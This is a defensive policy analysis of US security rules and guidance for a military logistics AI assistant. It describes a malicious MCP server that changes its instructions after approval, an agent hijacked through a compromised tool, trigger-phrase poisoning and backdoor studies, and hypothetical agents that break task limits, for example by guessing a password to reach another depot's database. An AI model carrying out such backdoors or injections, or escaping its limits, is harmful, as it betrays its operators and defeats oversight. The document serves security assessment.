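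NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 to promote the secure use of AI in national security systems and among defense contractors, MeriTalk reported. According to Lawfare, Congress gave the center a legal basis in the fiscal 2025 defense act. NSA describes its approach as "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, universities and other agencies. In principle, its intelligence is its main advantage over NIST, because a spy agency may know which attacks foreign governments are preparing. But the public sheets show little sign of such intelligence. The sheet on tool connections, for instance, cites academic papers, company blogs and software documentation.

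The existing AI center's place in the agency is unsettled. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that one of the new centers would be for AI, and that nobody had yet said what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. In October, the agency's website still listed the existing AI center under the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (NSA, 2026).

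The center's sheets contain only recommendations, although the NSA director can order agencies to act in an emergency. NSA usually "strongly encourages" organizations to adopt them. One sheet's main text consists of recommendations, even though its closing note sounds more like a requirement because it says NSA's duties include issuing "cybersecurity specifications and mitigations" for national security systems. An official can therefore authorize a system that follows none of this advice.

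### Deployment and data

The center's first release, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, came out in April 2024. NSA wrote it for owners of national security systems and defense contractors that deploy a model somebody else built, which is roughly the logistics command's position. NSA advises them to confirm a model's origin and integrity with signatures and hashes, protect the weights, and repeat the full evaluation before deploying a new version. The last recommendation is a good reason for the command to test an update before installing it, but the sheet can't extend CNSSI 1253's 30-day deadline.

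*AI Data Security* followed in May 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), it makes ten recommendations, mainly for civilian and defense agencies and private operators of critical infrastructure. The sheet covers three risks: data from outside suppliers, maliciously altered data, and drift, in which the data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. If the Army replaced its generators, for example, the assistant's old repair records would start to produce wrong answers, even without an attack.

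Many of the ten recommendations, such as encryption, access control and secure deletion, already have counterparts in SP 800-53. The recommendation to sign each approved revision of a dataset is more specific. For example, a supply officer could approve a set of repair records and sign its hash, and the training script would not run if the records no longer matched that hash. This would prevent training on records that a clerk changed after approval, but not on false records that the officer had approved.

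In December 2025, NSA and other agencies also issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. This guidance is more relevant to a system that adjusts generators itself than to one that answers questions about them.

### Models and data from suppliers

The supply chain guide comes from Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025). NSA endorsed it and posted it in March 2026. The guide links its risks to the numbered attacks in NIST's taxonomy, so a team can go from NIST's list to practical advice without waiting for the overlays. The links need checking, because the guide lists .031, NIST's number for copying a model, under exposure of training data. The guide doesn't map risks to SP 800-53 controls, so the team has to find the matching controls itself.

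For the assistant, the most useful measures are probably these:

- The supplier provides an AI bill of materials, a list of the components that went into the product, including sources of training data.
- The contractor keeps outside data on an isolated system until automated tests have looked for malicious content and poisoning.
- Engineers load models only from file formats that can't run code, or with a setting that reads the weights and nothing else. The guide says this rarely has significant downsides.
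- The command keeps a registry of model versions that it has tested and approved.

The guide also suggests training several models on different subsets of the data and comparing them. The contractor could leave out one depot's records at a time. If the assistant stopped recommending an odd pump only when a particular depot's records were left out, somebody should read those records. Each comparison requires another round of training, and the Australian Signals Directorate concedes that the method may be impractical where the risk is lower.

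The guide also says that a checksum can't reveal tampering before the publisher released the file. Performance tests have a similar weakness, because the comparison is worthless if somebody has also poisoned the reference data.

### Should the assistant send email at all?

The advice on agents is harder to reconcile with the logistics assistant. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which NSA and four other agencies co-wrote, tells organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The assistant counts as an agent if it can send an order by itself, and its repair records are sensitive. On a strict reading, the command should let the assistant draft orders but have a supply officer send them.

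The guide isn't entirely consistent about restricting agents to low-risk tasks. It opens by stating that agents already support mission-critical work in defense, and later recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks wouldn't take. An official could reasonably treat the restriction as a default and ask for written reasons to depart from it.

One of its scenarios closely resembles the assistant's situation. An organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted account.

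Some of the recommended measures go further than the text of AC-6 (Least Privilege). Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and credentials that expire when the job is done. The system should check permission at every action, because an attacker can exploit an approval that was granted at startup and never rechecked. People, not the agent, should decide in advance which actions need approval. Agents also shouldn't be able to write to their own logs. An assessor could test the permission checks quite easily by withdrawing the assistant's permission to send mail while it is running and seeing whether the next message goes out.

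The agencies are much less confident about testing the agent's own behavior. They warn that agents may act differently when being evaluated, and that weaknesses in current methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". They still want organizations to manage AI security within existing frameworks, which depend on assessors finding out whether safeguards produce the desired result. Officials who follow this advice should therefore keep using the assessment process but place only limited trust in the test results.

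### Tools that change after approval

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. With MCP, the assistant could search a parts catalogue through one server (a program that offers tools to the model) and send mail through another. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that adoption has outpaced security. For example, the protocol makes authorization optional, and many implementations don't authenticate users.

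The most awkward problem for accreditation is that an approved server can often change what it does without a new approval. Researchers demonstrated this with an MCP connection to WhatsApp. Their malicious server showed a harmless instruction when a user installed it, then switched to a harmful one after its second use and got the user's software to expose private messages. The command could similarly authorize the assistant with a harmless catalogue tool that became dangerous a week later, with no change to the model or to any file on the command's machines.

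NSA recommends running MCP servers locally for private data, separating tools for public data from tools for sensitive data, and limiting each tool's access to what it needs. It also recommends scanning the network for unapproved MCP servers and, to limit leaks, filtering outgoing connections so that they can reach only specified addresses. The filter works even when the model has been fooled, but it does not stop data from going to a permitted address, and a supplier who hides an instruction in a letter may well be a permitted recipient.

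NSA also suggests signing messages and giving them an expiry time. A signature shows who sent a request and that nobody altered it on the way. But if a letter tricks the assistant into requesting the wrong thing, the request will still carry a valid signature. The sheet addresses this separately by advising that each tool's output be treated as untrusted input to the next step.

### When nobody attacked the agent

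In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for dealing with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and in doing so breaks the limits on its task or escapes human oversight. An incident caused primarily by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor doesn't count, because somebody did give an instruction. If the assistant couldn't find a part and guessed a password to search another depot's database, that would count. A control mapping built from NIST's list of attacks has no entry for this, since there is no attack. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to organizations that deploy them. They include restricting network access to approved destinations, building a fast way to stop an agent, and assuming that agents will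 frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The document links its practices to the Cybersecurity Framework, so a team would have to work out the equivalent SP 800-53 controls itself.

### How advice becomes a requirement

As with DoD's guide, the simplest way to make this advice count is to write it into the security plan during tailoring. Many controls are general enough for a command to borrow the missing detail from a sheet:

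| Control | Advice the command could use | Possible entry in the assistant's plan |
|---|---|---|
| SR-4, Provenance | Get an AI bill of materials | The contractor lists every dataset and model it used |
| SI-7, integrity checks | Keep a registry of approved models | The server loads a model only if its hash matches the registry |
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Require human approval for high-impact actions | The assistant drafts orders and a supply officer sends them |
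| AU-2, Event Logging | Record what information an agent retrieved | The log shows which documents the assistant read before drafting each message |
| SI-15, Information Output Filtering | Check each tool's output before passing it on | A filter inspects catalogue results before the model receives them |

With the AU-2 entry, an investigator could see that the assistant had read a supplier's letter just before it wrote the message, which an ordinary mail log would not show.

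If the plan doesn't mention the advice, an assessor can still use it to judge whether a control is adequate. Suppose the command reports that AC-6 is satisfied because the assistant's account can only send mail. An assessor who knows the agent guide might ask why the account can send mail without approval, and report that as a weakness. The finding would have to be based on AC-6 rather than the guide.

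CNSS could make the advice binding on national security systems by putting it in a directive or an overlay. The Pentagon could make it binding on suppliers through contracts, and section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act orders security standards for that purpose.

It is hard to say how often any of this happens because agencies seldom publish security plans or assessment reports. Neither the agent guide nor the MCP sheet describes an actual authorization in which NSA's advice changed the outcome.

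### The guidance that Congress ordered

Section 6601 of the same act, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires NSA to develop more specific guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) reproduces the text. NSA must identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, focusing on the particular challenges of protecting it from theft or sabotage. It must also identify the parts of the supply chain and development process that would help an adversary build its own AI or compromise American systems, and strategies for detecting attacks and recovering from them.

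The section says NSA "shall publish" the guidance, but sets no deadline and lets the agency choose between classified and unclassified versions. It doesn't require anyone to follow the guidance.

As of 2 December 2026, NSA had not presented anything on its public list of publications as the section 6601 guidance. A classified version may exist. The closest public item is probably an 8 September advisory on Chinese companies' "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American AI companies. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, so these campaigns are a form of model extraction.

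The part on sabotage may matter more to the logistics command than the part on theft, because existing controls protect much better against someone copying the weights file than against a state corrupting the model before delivery. NSA's intelligence on how states attempt this sabotage could give an assessor information that published research can't.

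## What do statutes and presidential orders require of the Pentagon and its contractors?

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets military policy, requires the NSA guidance on theft and sabotage. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) identifies nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. Many are meant to speed up adoption. Those on security mainly tell the Pentagon to write policies and standards, so an official deciding on the logistics assistant today has several statutory deadlines but very little text to apply.

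### Section 1512: a policy for the whole department

Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to establish a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy must address seven threats, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025): model serialization attacks (malicious code hidden in a model file), model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and supply chain attacks.

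The policy would have to go further on prompt injection than DoD's tailoring guide, which never uses the term. But Congress's list omits evasion, such as painting a truck to fool a drone's classifier, which doesn't involve tampering with the model, copying it or touching its supply chain. The department could still add evasion, because Congress introduced the list with "including". The policy must also set standards for testing and monitoring systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", but it is hard to describe an enemy painting its own truck as unauthorized.

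The policy must cover a system's whole life cycle, require staff training and adopt "industry-recognized frameworks". The section doesn't name any framework or mention SP 800-53 or authorizing officials. The department could therefore comply by adopting NIST's overlays, MITRE's ATLAS or another such framework.

Congress also required a review of how well the department's existing practices work, with a report due to the House and Senate armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in defenses against AI-specific threats, assess the risk from AI software that staff use without permission, and consider commercial tools that protect a model while it runs.

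### Section 1513: rules for contractors

Section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA concerns the companies that supply the Pentagon's AI. It requires a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards, followed by a change to the Pentagon's contracting rules (the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or DFARS) or "other similar action" to make contractors follow those standards. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text.

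The framework has to cover insider threats, data poisoning, adversarial tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It applies to any company with an agreement to develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, and it protects weights and training data as well as source code. For the logistics assistant, this includes the contractor that fine-tunes the model and the company that hosts it. A firm that only sells the contractor extra repair data has no agreement with the department, so the requirements would apply to that firm only if the contractor had to pass them on.

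The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems and must protect them at a level similar to that of a national security system. A company training a frontier model might therefore need controls close to those in CNSSI 1253 on its own commercial computers. For less capable systems, the requirements should be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do.

Congress wants any additional high-end requirements to suit all of the department's software where feasible, with AI-specific components only where necessary. NIST made much the same choice when it based its overlays on existing controls. The framework should also draw on NIST's SP 800 series and extend existing Pentagon programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

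### Building on a suspended program

CMMC is a tiered program that checks whether defense contractors protect sensitive government information on their own systems. It relies mainly on SP 800-171, a NIST list of requirements for keeping such information confidential. Confidentiality is only part of AI security, so a contractor could meet every requirement in SP 800-171 and still deliver an AI assistant trained on false repair records.

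In the program's first phase, many contractors assessed themselves. The second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many of them to hire outside assessors. On 13 July, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its acquisition chief, Michael Duffey, suspended the second phase and set up a task force to review the whole program, DefenseScoop reported. Contracting officers must remove the requirement for outside assessments from current contracts and open solicitations, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). Contractors must still meet SP 800-171 and report cyber incidents.

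Contractors must still assess themselves honestly. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns that an inaccurate self-assessment can lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the government.

By September, the department had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of them supporting the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Davies said the program should be more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time. That criticism applies even more strongly to a system like the assistant, which can change substantially between assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force outlined some short- and medium-term steps in late October. The department is still redesigning the program that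 the AI framework has to extend.

### Foreign models, assessment teams and deadlines

Section 1532 comes closest to a rule an assessor could apply immediately. It bars the department from acquiring or using AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and developers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research or counterterrorism.

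The ban depends on who made a model, which is easier to check than whether the model is safe, but it would allow an American model with a backdoor. To comply, the command needs to know where the assistant's original model came from, so it has a practical reason to apply SR-4 (Provenance) to the model as well as the servers.

Section 1533 creates a team, led by the chief digital and AI officer, to set standards for assessing the department's AI models. The team's framework is due by 1 June 2027 and must include testing procedures, performance standards and security requirements. The department then has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that developers release new frontier models many times a year, so a model could be released and replaced before anyone had to assess it.

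They also question the definition of "major", which requires at least 500 users a year and excludes systems used only for research and testing. An assistant for 200 mechanics at one depot would fall below that threshold, while an Army-wide version would probably exceed it. The number of users is a poor measure of potential harm, because a targeting tool might have only a few dozen. The act requires the team to set assessment levels by the risk of each use, but it is unclear how the framework would apply to smaller systems.

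Section 6603, which concerns intelligence agencies, covers the use of publicly available models in classified environments and calls for testing standards for common uses of AI. The Congressional Research Service lists the qualities the tests should evaluate, including performance, safety, fairness and lawfulness. The list doesn't name security, though a tester could reasonably consider it part of "trustworthiness".

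Two less prominent provisions could affect authorizations sooner. Section 1521 requires mandatory timelines for authorizing officials to consider cloud-hosted services. If the assistant runs in a commercial cloud, the official may have to decide before testers finish trying to attack the assistant. Section 1507 requires the Secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain red teams. Those teams support operational testing, and the department will need people with similar skills to test models.

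### What the Pentagon has delivered

| Requirement | Deadline | Public record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 policy | 16 June 2026 | No public copy found |
| Section 1512 report to Congress | 31 August 2026 | No public copy found |
| Section 1513 status update to Congress | 16 June 2026 | No public copy found |
| Section 1513 framework and contract rule | None | No public copy found |
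| Section 1533 assessment framework | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Section 1533 assessments of major systems | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

On 19 July, a month after the deadline for the section 1512 policy, the online library of the Department of War's chief information officer listed the AI tailoring guide and the memo suspending CMMC's second phase, but no AI security policy. The library is the best evidence on whether the policy exists, but the policy may be in a section of memos that only holders of a department identity card can open.

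The absence of the reports is even harder to interpret, because the act requires the Pentagon to send them to congressional committees, not to publish them. In early August, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the section 1512 report as still to come. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that the deadline for the section 1513 update had passed, but did not say whether Congress had received it.

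Congress set no deadline for the contract rule. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) compares the rule with CMMC, which began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense act and reached its final form only in autumn 2025. On a similar timetable, the AI rule would be final around the end of 2031, a year after the section 1533 team is due to disband.

### NSPM-11 and control over a deployed model

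President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026 to speed up the adoption of AI in national security. The memorandum also says AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. No control in SP 800-53 requires this of a model.

The White House gave CNSS and its own budget office 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy governing AI in national security systems. The policy should be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for other federal systems. Defense and intelligence leaders had until 3 October to draft baseline AI security practices and standard methods for testing models, which may matter more to assessors. White House officials review both drafts before any publication, and the testing methods may be classified.

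NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement applies across the Department of War, so it could cover the unclassified logistics assistant. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts to the extent the law permits, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

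The approval requirement would let the command's engineers test a new version of the model before the supplier switches to it, and let the official decide whether the change needs a fresh review. But "materially modify" is undefined, so a supplier that discovers a dangerous new jailbreak might have to wait for approval before blocking it, while attackers continue to use it.

The ban on the *capability* to disable a model is harder to meet, because a company that hosts the assistant can switch off its servers whatever its contract says. The command could instead run a copy of the weights on government hardware, but it would then need staff to maintain the model, and some suppliers won't hand over their weights.

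NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's October 2024 directive on AI, and "associated guidance". That guidance probably includes the AI risk framework issued under the directive, which WilmerHale had thought might inform the section 1533 team's work (*What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025). In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at NSA, says Biden's approach relied on voluntary testing through NIST, while the new one makes assurance a condition of contracts. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" in the substance.

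Executive Order 14409, signed three days before NSPM-11, adds little that an assessor could enforce. The Washington Examiner reported that the order promotes the use of AI in cyber defense and explicitly rejects a licensing regime for AI development. The order's arrangements for the most advanced models, including a proposed clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, are voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring.

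### Is a supplier's influence a security risk?

The restrictions on suppliers followed a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits on using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to put their AI on classified networks.

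In August, a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

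The argument about influence could apply to any AI supplier, because every company that trains a model shapes its behavior, and a company that also hosts the model can change it later. Anthropic's contractual limits revealed a disagreement, but a supplier that accepts every government term has the same technical access.

If the command keeps its own copy of the weights, integrity checks under SI-7 would show an authorizing official changes made after delivery, but not what the supplier trained in beforehand. The checks also don't settle the dispute's policy question of who decides what the military may do with a model, a decision Nguyen thinks Congress should make.

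### Bills before Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would change the authorization process by standardizing the Risk Management Framework across the military services, with machine-readable records and real-time monitoring. It would also require "authoritative" security standards for AI agents, which could fill a gap that NIST's unfinished agent overlay leaves for the logistics assistant. But the bill would also set up a department-wide system for deploying agents "at scale and speed", so the department might well deploy them before the standards are ready.

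The House and Senate committee versions of the bill both had provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Congress was still working on the bill on 3 December, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

A separate October bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would set reporting requirements for frontier models already in use. It would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). These companies would have to disclose who has access to model weights, how they protect their models, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. They would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen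 weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious model vulnerabilities within seven days of determining that they are material. They would also have to confirm at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

This would help the command because testing with three hundred hostile prompts might miss a weakness that the developer had already seen elsewhere. But the reports would go to Pentagon leaders, so the official responsible for the assistant would benefit only if the department passed on the relevant parts. The contractor that fine-tunes the model would probably fall well below the $100 million threshold, so the command would still have to deal with that contractor's training data itself.

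### Mandates, delay and small suppliers

The Pentagon's priorities are one reason to put requirements into law. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and created a Barrier Removal Board. The board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. It could presumably waive advice from DoD's tailoring guide, but not the ban in section 1532.

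Sections 1512 and 1513 give weaker protection than they seem to, because only the duty to write a policy or framework is plainly statutory. The board might therefore claim the power to waive individual requirements within the policy or framework. Lawfare suggests that the department may also carry out section 1533 with less emphasis on safety than Congress intended, though it sees more agreement between the department and Congress on the cybersecurity of AI. Execution could also be a problem, since Courtney finds in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for program managers, that neither the strategy nor the act closes the gaps there.

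Delaying approval of a new model also creates security risks, because staff may turn to unapproved tools or keep using an older model that is easier to hijack. Congress recognized the problem and required the Secretary to weigh the benefits of any contractor rule against the harm of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favor speed and want Congress to check that it takes risks such as adversarial tampering seriously.

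CMMC is a discouraging precedent for small suppliers. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate of over $7 billion in compliance costs for small businesses, and government research suggesting that many companies would leave the defense market. Losing them could be serious for AI, where the specialist who understands maintenance records may work at a firm of twenty people. The Senate committee's proposed grants would help pay for CMMC certification, but a small firm would still need to find someone who understands attacks on models.

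Supporters of outside assessment also have a point. Travis argues in *The Cyber AB’s Response to the DoW’s Reforming CMMC* that nothing can replace third-party verification and that self-assessment has already failed among defense contractors. Travis runs the body that accredits CMMC assessors and so has an interest in keeping outside assessment, just as the contractors who welcomed the pause have an interest in avoiding its cost. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, also opposes loosening the standard.

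Self-assessment is probably even less reliable for AI than for ordinary security. A small contractor can tell whether its laptops are encrypted, but it may not know whether its training data contains a backdoor. An outside assessor with a CMMC checklist wouldn't know either, so extending the certification to AI without changing it would add cost without much protection.

A better contractor rule would assign each security task to the party that can do it. Section 1513 allows this because it calls for requirements tailored to each company's work. The model's developer could report known weaknesses and incidents, and the host could protect the weights and announce changes. The small contractor could list its datasets and sign each approved version. The department could test the finished assistant, since it has to accept the remaining risk.

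## Can integrity and supply-chain controls stop poisoned data and tampered models?

Most integrity and supply-chain controls, such as dataset signatures, work well against file tampering but poorly against attacks that make a model learn the wrong thing.

### Where poison gets in

The company that trained the assistant's original model probably took much of the training text from the public web, which anyone can add to. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27 percent of DOLMA, a widely used training dataset.

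Fine-tuning gives an attacker a second chance, since a depot clerk or a contractor's employee could plant repair records. Someone could also put a tampered model on a public download site under a trusted company's name. The model file may even contain a program that runs as soon as an engineer opens it, in which case the attacker doesn't need to influence the model's answers.

### How much poison is enough?

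*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models were given proportionally more data, up to 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

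The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the connection would write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish. To measure this, the team used perplexity, which is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

for a text of T tokens, and is higher when the text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

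The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. If every document had been as long as the poisoned ones, the training data would have contained about 155 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have had less than a 2 percent chance of seeing any of the 250.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which matters more to the command because the command can influence that stage. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. The model did about as well on standard tests as one fine-tuned without poison, so an ordinary acceptance test would not have revealed the backdoor.

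These results have limits. Producing gibberish or switching languages is simple, and a backdoor that makes the assistant email records to a particular address might need more examples. The largest model tested was also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

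Studies disagree about whether the number of poisoned examples determines an attack's success. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a different attack in which 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 and 6,000, so the percentage mattered, not the number. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that, across 24 models of up to 72 billion parameters, larger models were significantly more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data. An official therefore can't safely assume that a larger model or dataset will offset the effect of poisoned data.

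### Clean data can make poison stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed that adding clean data can even activate poisoned data. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

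The extra training time doesn't explain this. Training for just as long on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4 percent.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression. Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers. Suppose the model gives weight a to the task (continuing a list of numbers) and weight b to the name Michael, and the task is three times as strong a signal as the name. With N poisoned and M clean examples, training minimizes

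N(1 − 3a − b)² + M(3a)² + λ(a² + b²)

where 1 stands for German and λ is a small penalty on large weights. With no clean data, the cheapest way to fit the poisoned examples is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the model mostly attributes German to the task. If Michael then asks for a story, the task is absent and the score is only 0.1. With plenty of clean data, the same task appears without German, which forces a toward 0 and b toward 1. Michael's name alone is now enough.

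The effect also appeared when the poisoned data paired Michael's name with real but outdated bird names. Trained on this data alone, the model wrote like someone from the nineteenth century in about 8 percent of its answers to Michael. After the team added current bird names under other users' names, the figure was 72 percent. The models were small, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. But repair records from different depots closely resemble one another. If the contractor tested each depot's records by training on them separately, it could approve every batch and still create a backdoor by combining them.

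The bird names also show that poisoned records can be true. Attackers can defeat the screening of training data, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the data is safe.

### Which controls apply

Seven controls provide most of the integrity and supply-chain protection. SI-7 requires integrity checks. SR-3 (Supply Chain Controls and Processes) requires a process for finding and correcting weaknesses in the supply chain, SR-4 covers provenance, and SR-11 (Component Authenticity) is meant to keep out counterfeits. CM-3 requires review and approval of changes to a system, and CM-5 limits who can make them. SA-11 requires the developer to test the system. All but SR-4 are in NIST's moderate baseline.

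| Entry point | Most relevant controls | What they can do | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web data | SR-3, SR-4 | Make the supplier record where its text came from | A poisoned page on a reputable site |
| Fine-tuning data | CM-3, CM-5, SI-7, SR-4 | Limit who can edit the dataset and detect changes after approval | A planted record from someone authorized to write it |
| Downloaded model | SI-7, SR-4, SR-11 | Show that the files came from the named supplier | A backdoor that the supplier doesn't know about |
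| Model file that runs code | CM-3, SI-7 | Keep unapproved files off the server | Malicious code in an approved file |

SA-11 can help with all four, but only if the developer's tests happen to include the trigger or a scan for hidden code.

The existing guides are weakest on data that was poisoned before it was acquired. SAFE-AI tells assessors to look for hashes as evidence that training data has not been tampered with. It also has them ask how the system ensures that data was not "pre-poisoned prior to acquisition", but its sample answer leaves the method blank. Neither guide applies SR-11 to model weights. SAFE-AI's question about counterfeits covers only the platform software. The DoD guide leaves SR-11 out of its lists but assigns models SR-4(3), which has much the same purpose.

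### Model files that run code

Pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, stores instructions for rebuilding an object along with its contents. An attacker can add instructions that start any program, which then runs with the permissions of whoever opened the file. An engineer who opens a tampered model just to inspect it could give an intruder access to the contractor's network.

This is the easiest of the four problems to fix, because safer formats such as safetensors hold the weights and a description of them but no executable code. The command can refuse pickle files and have its server enforce the rule. It could base the rule on SC-18(4), which prevents the automatic execution of mobile code (code that arrives from elsewhere and runs without a normal installation). DoD assigns this control to models. NIST wrote it with code such as web scripts in mind, so the security plan should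 state that the control covers model files.

An assessor who relies on SAFE-AI could miss this flaw, which is technically called "insecure deserialization". SAFE-AI has an entry for it, but the entry is mostly about malicious prompts, and the only control it assigns to the model is SI-10, which concerns input validation.

### What a signed model proves

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights and configuration settings. To sign it, the producer computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a document called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. The customer verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes, and accepts the model only if they all match the manifest. A signature is stronger evidence than a checksum posted beside the download because an intruder who can replace the model may also be able to replace the checksum, but would need the producer's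 key to forge the signature.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim:

- An integrity claim identifies the exact files that the signer released.
- A provenance claim describes how the signer made the model and from what data.
- A property claim reports something about the model, such as its score on a test.

Someone has to be accountable for each claim. If a supplier signs a false statement about its data, the signature will still be valid, but the customer will know which supplier to stop trusting.

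CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. Customers should verify the model after downloading it and again just before loading it. Signing keys also need protection, since a thief could use them to sign a malicious model. Short-lived certificates reduce that risk.

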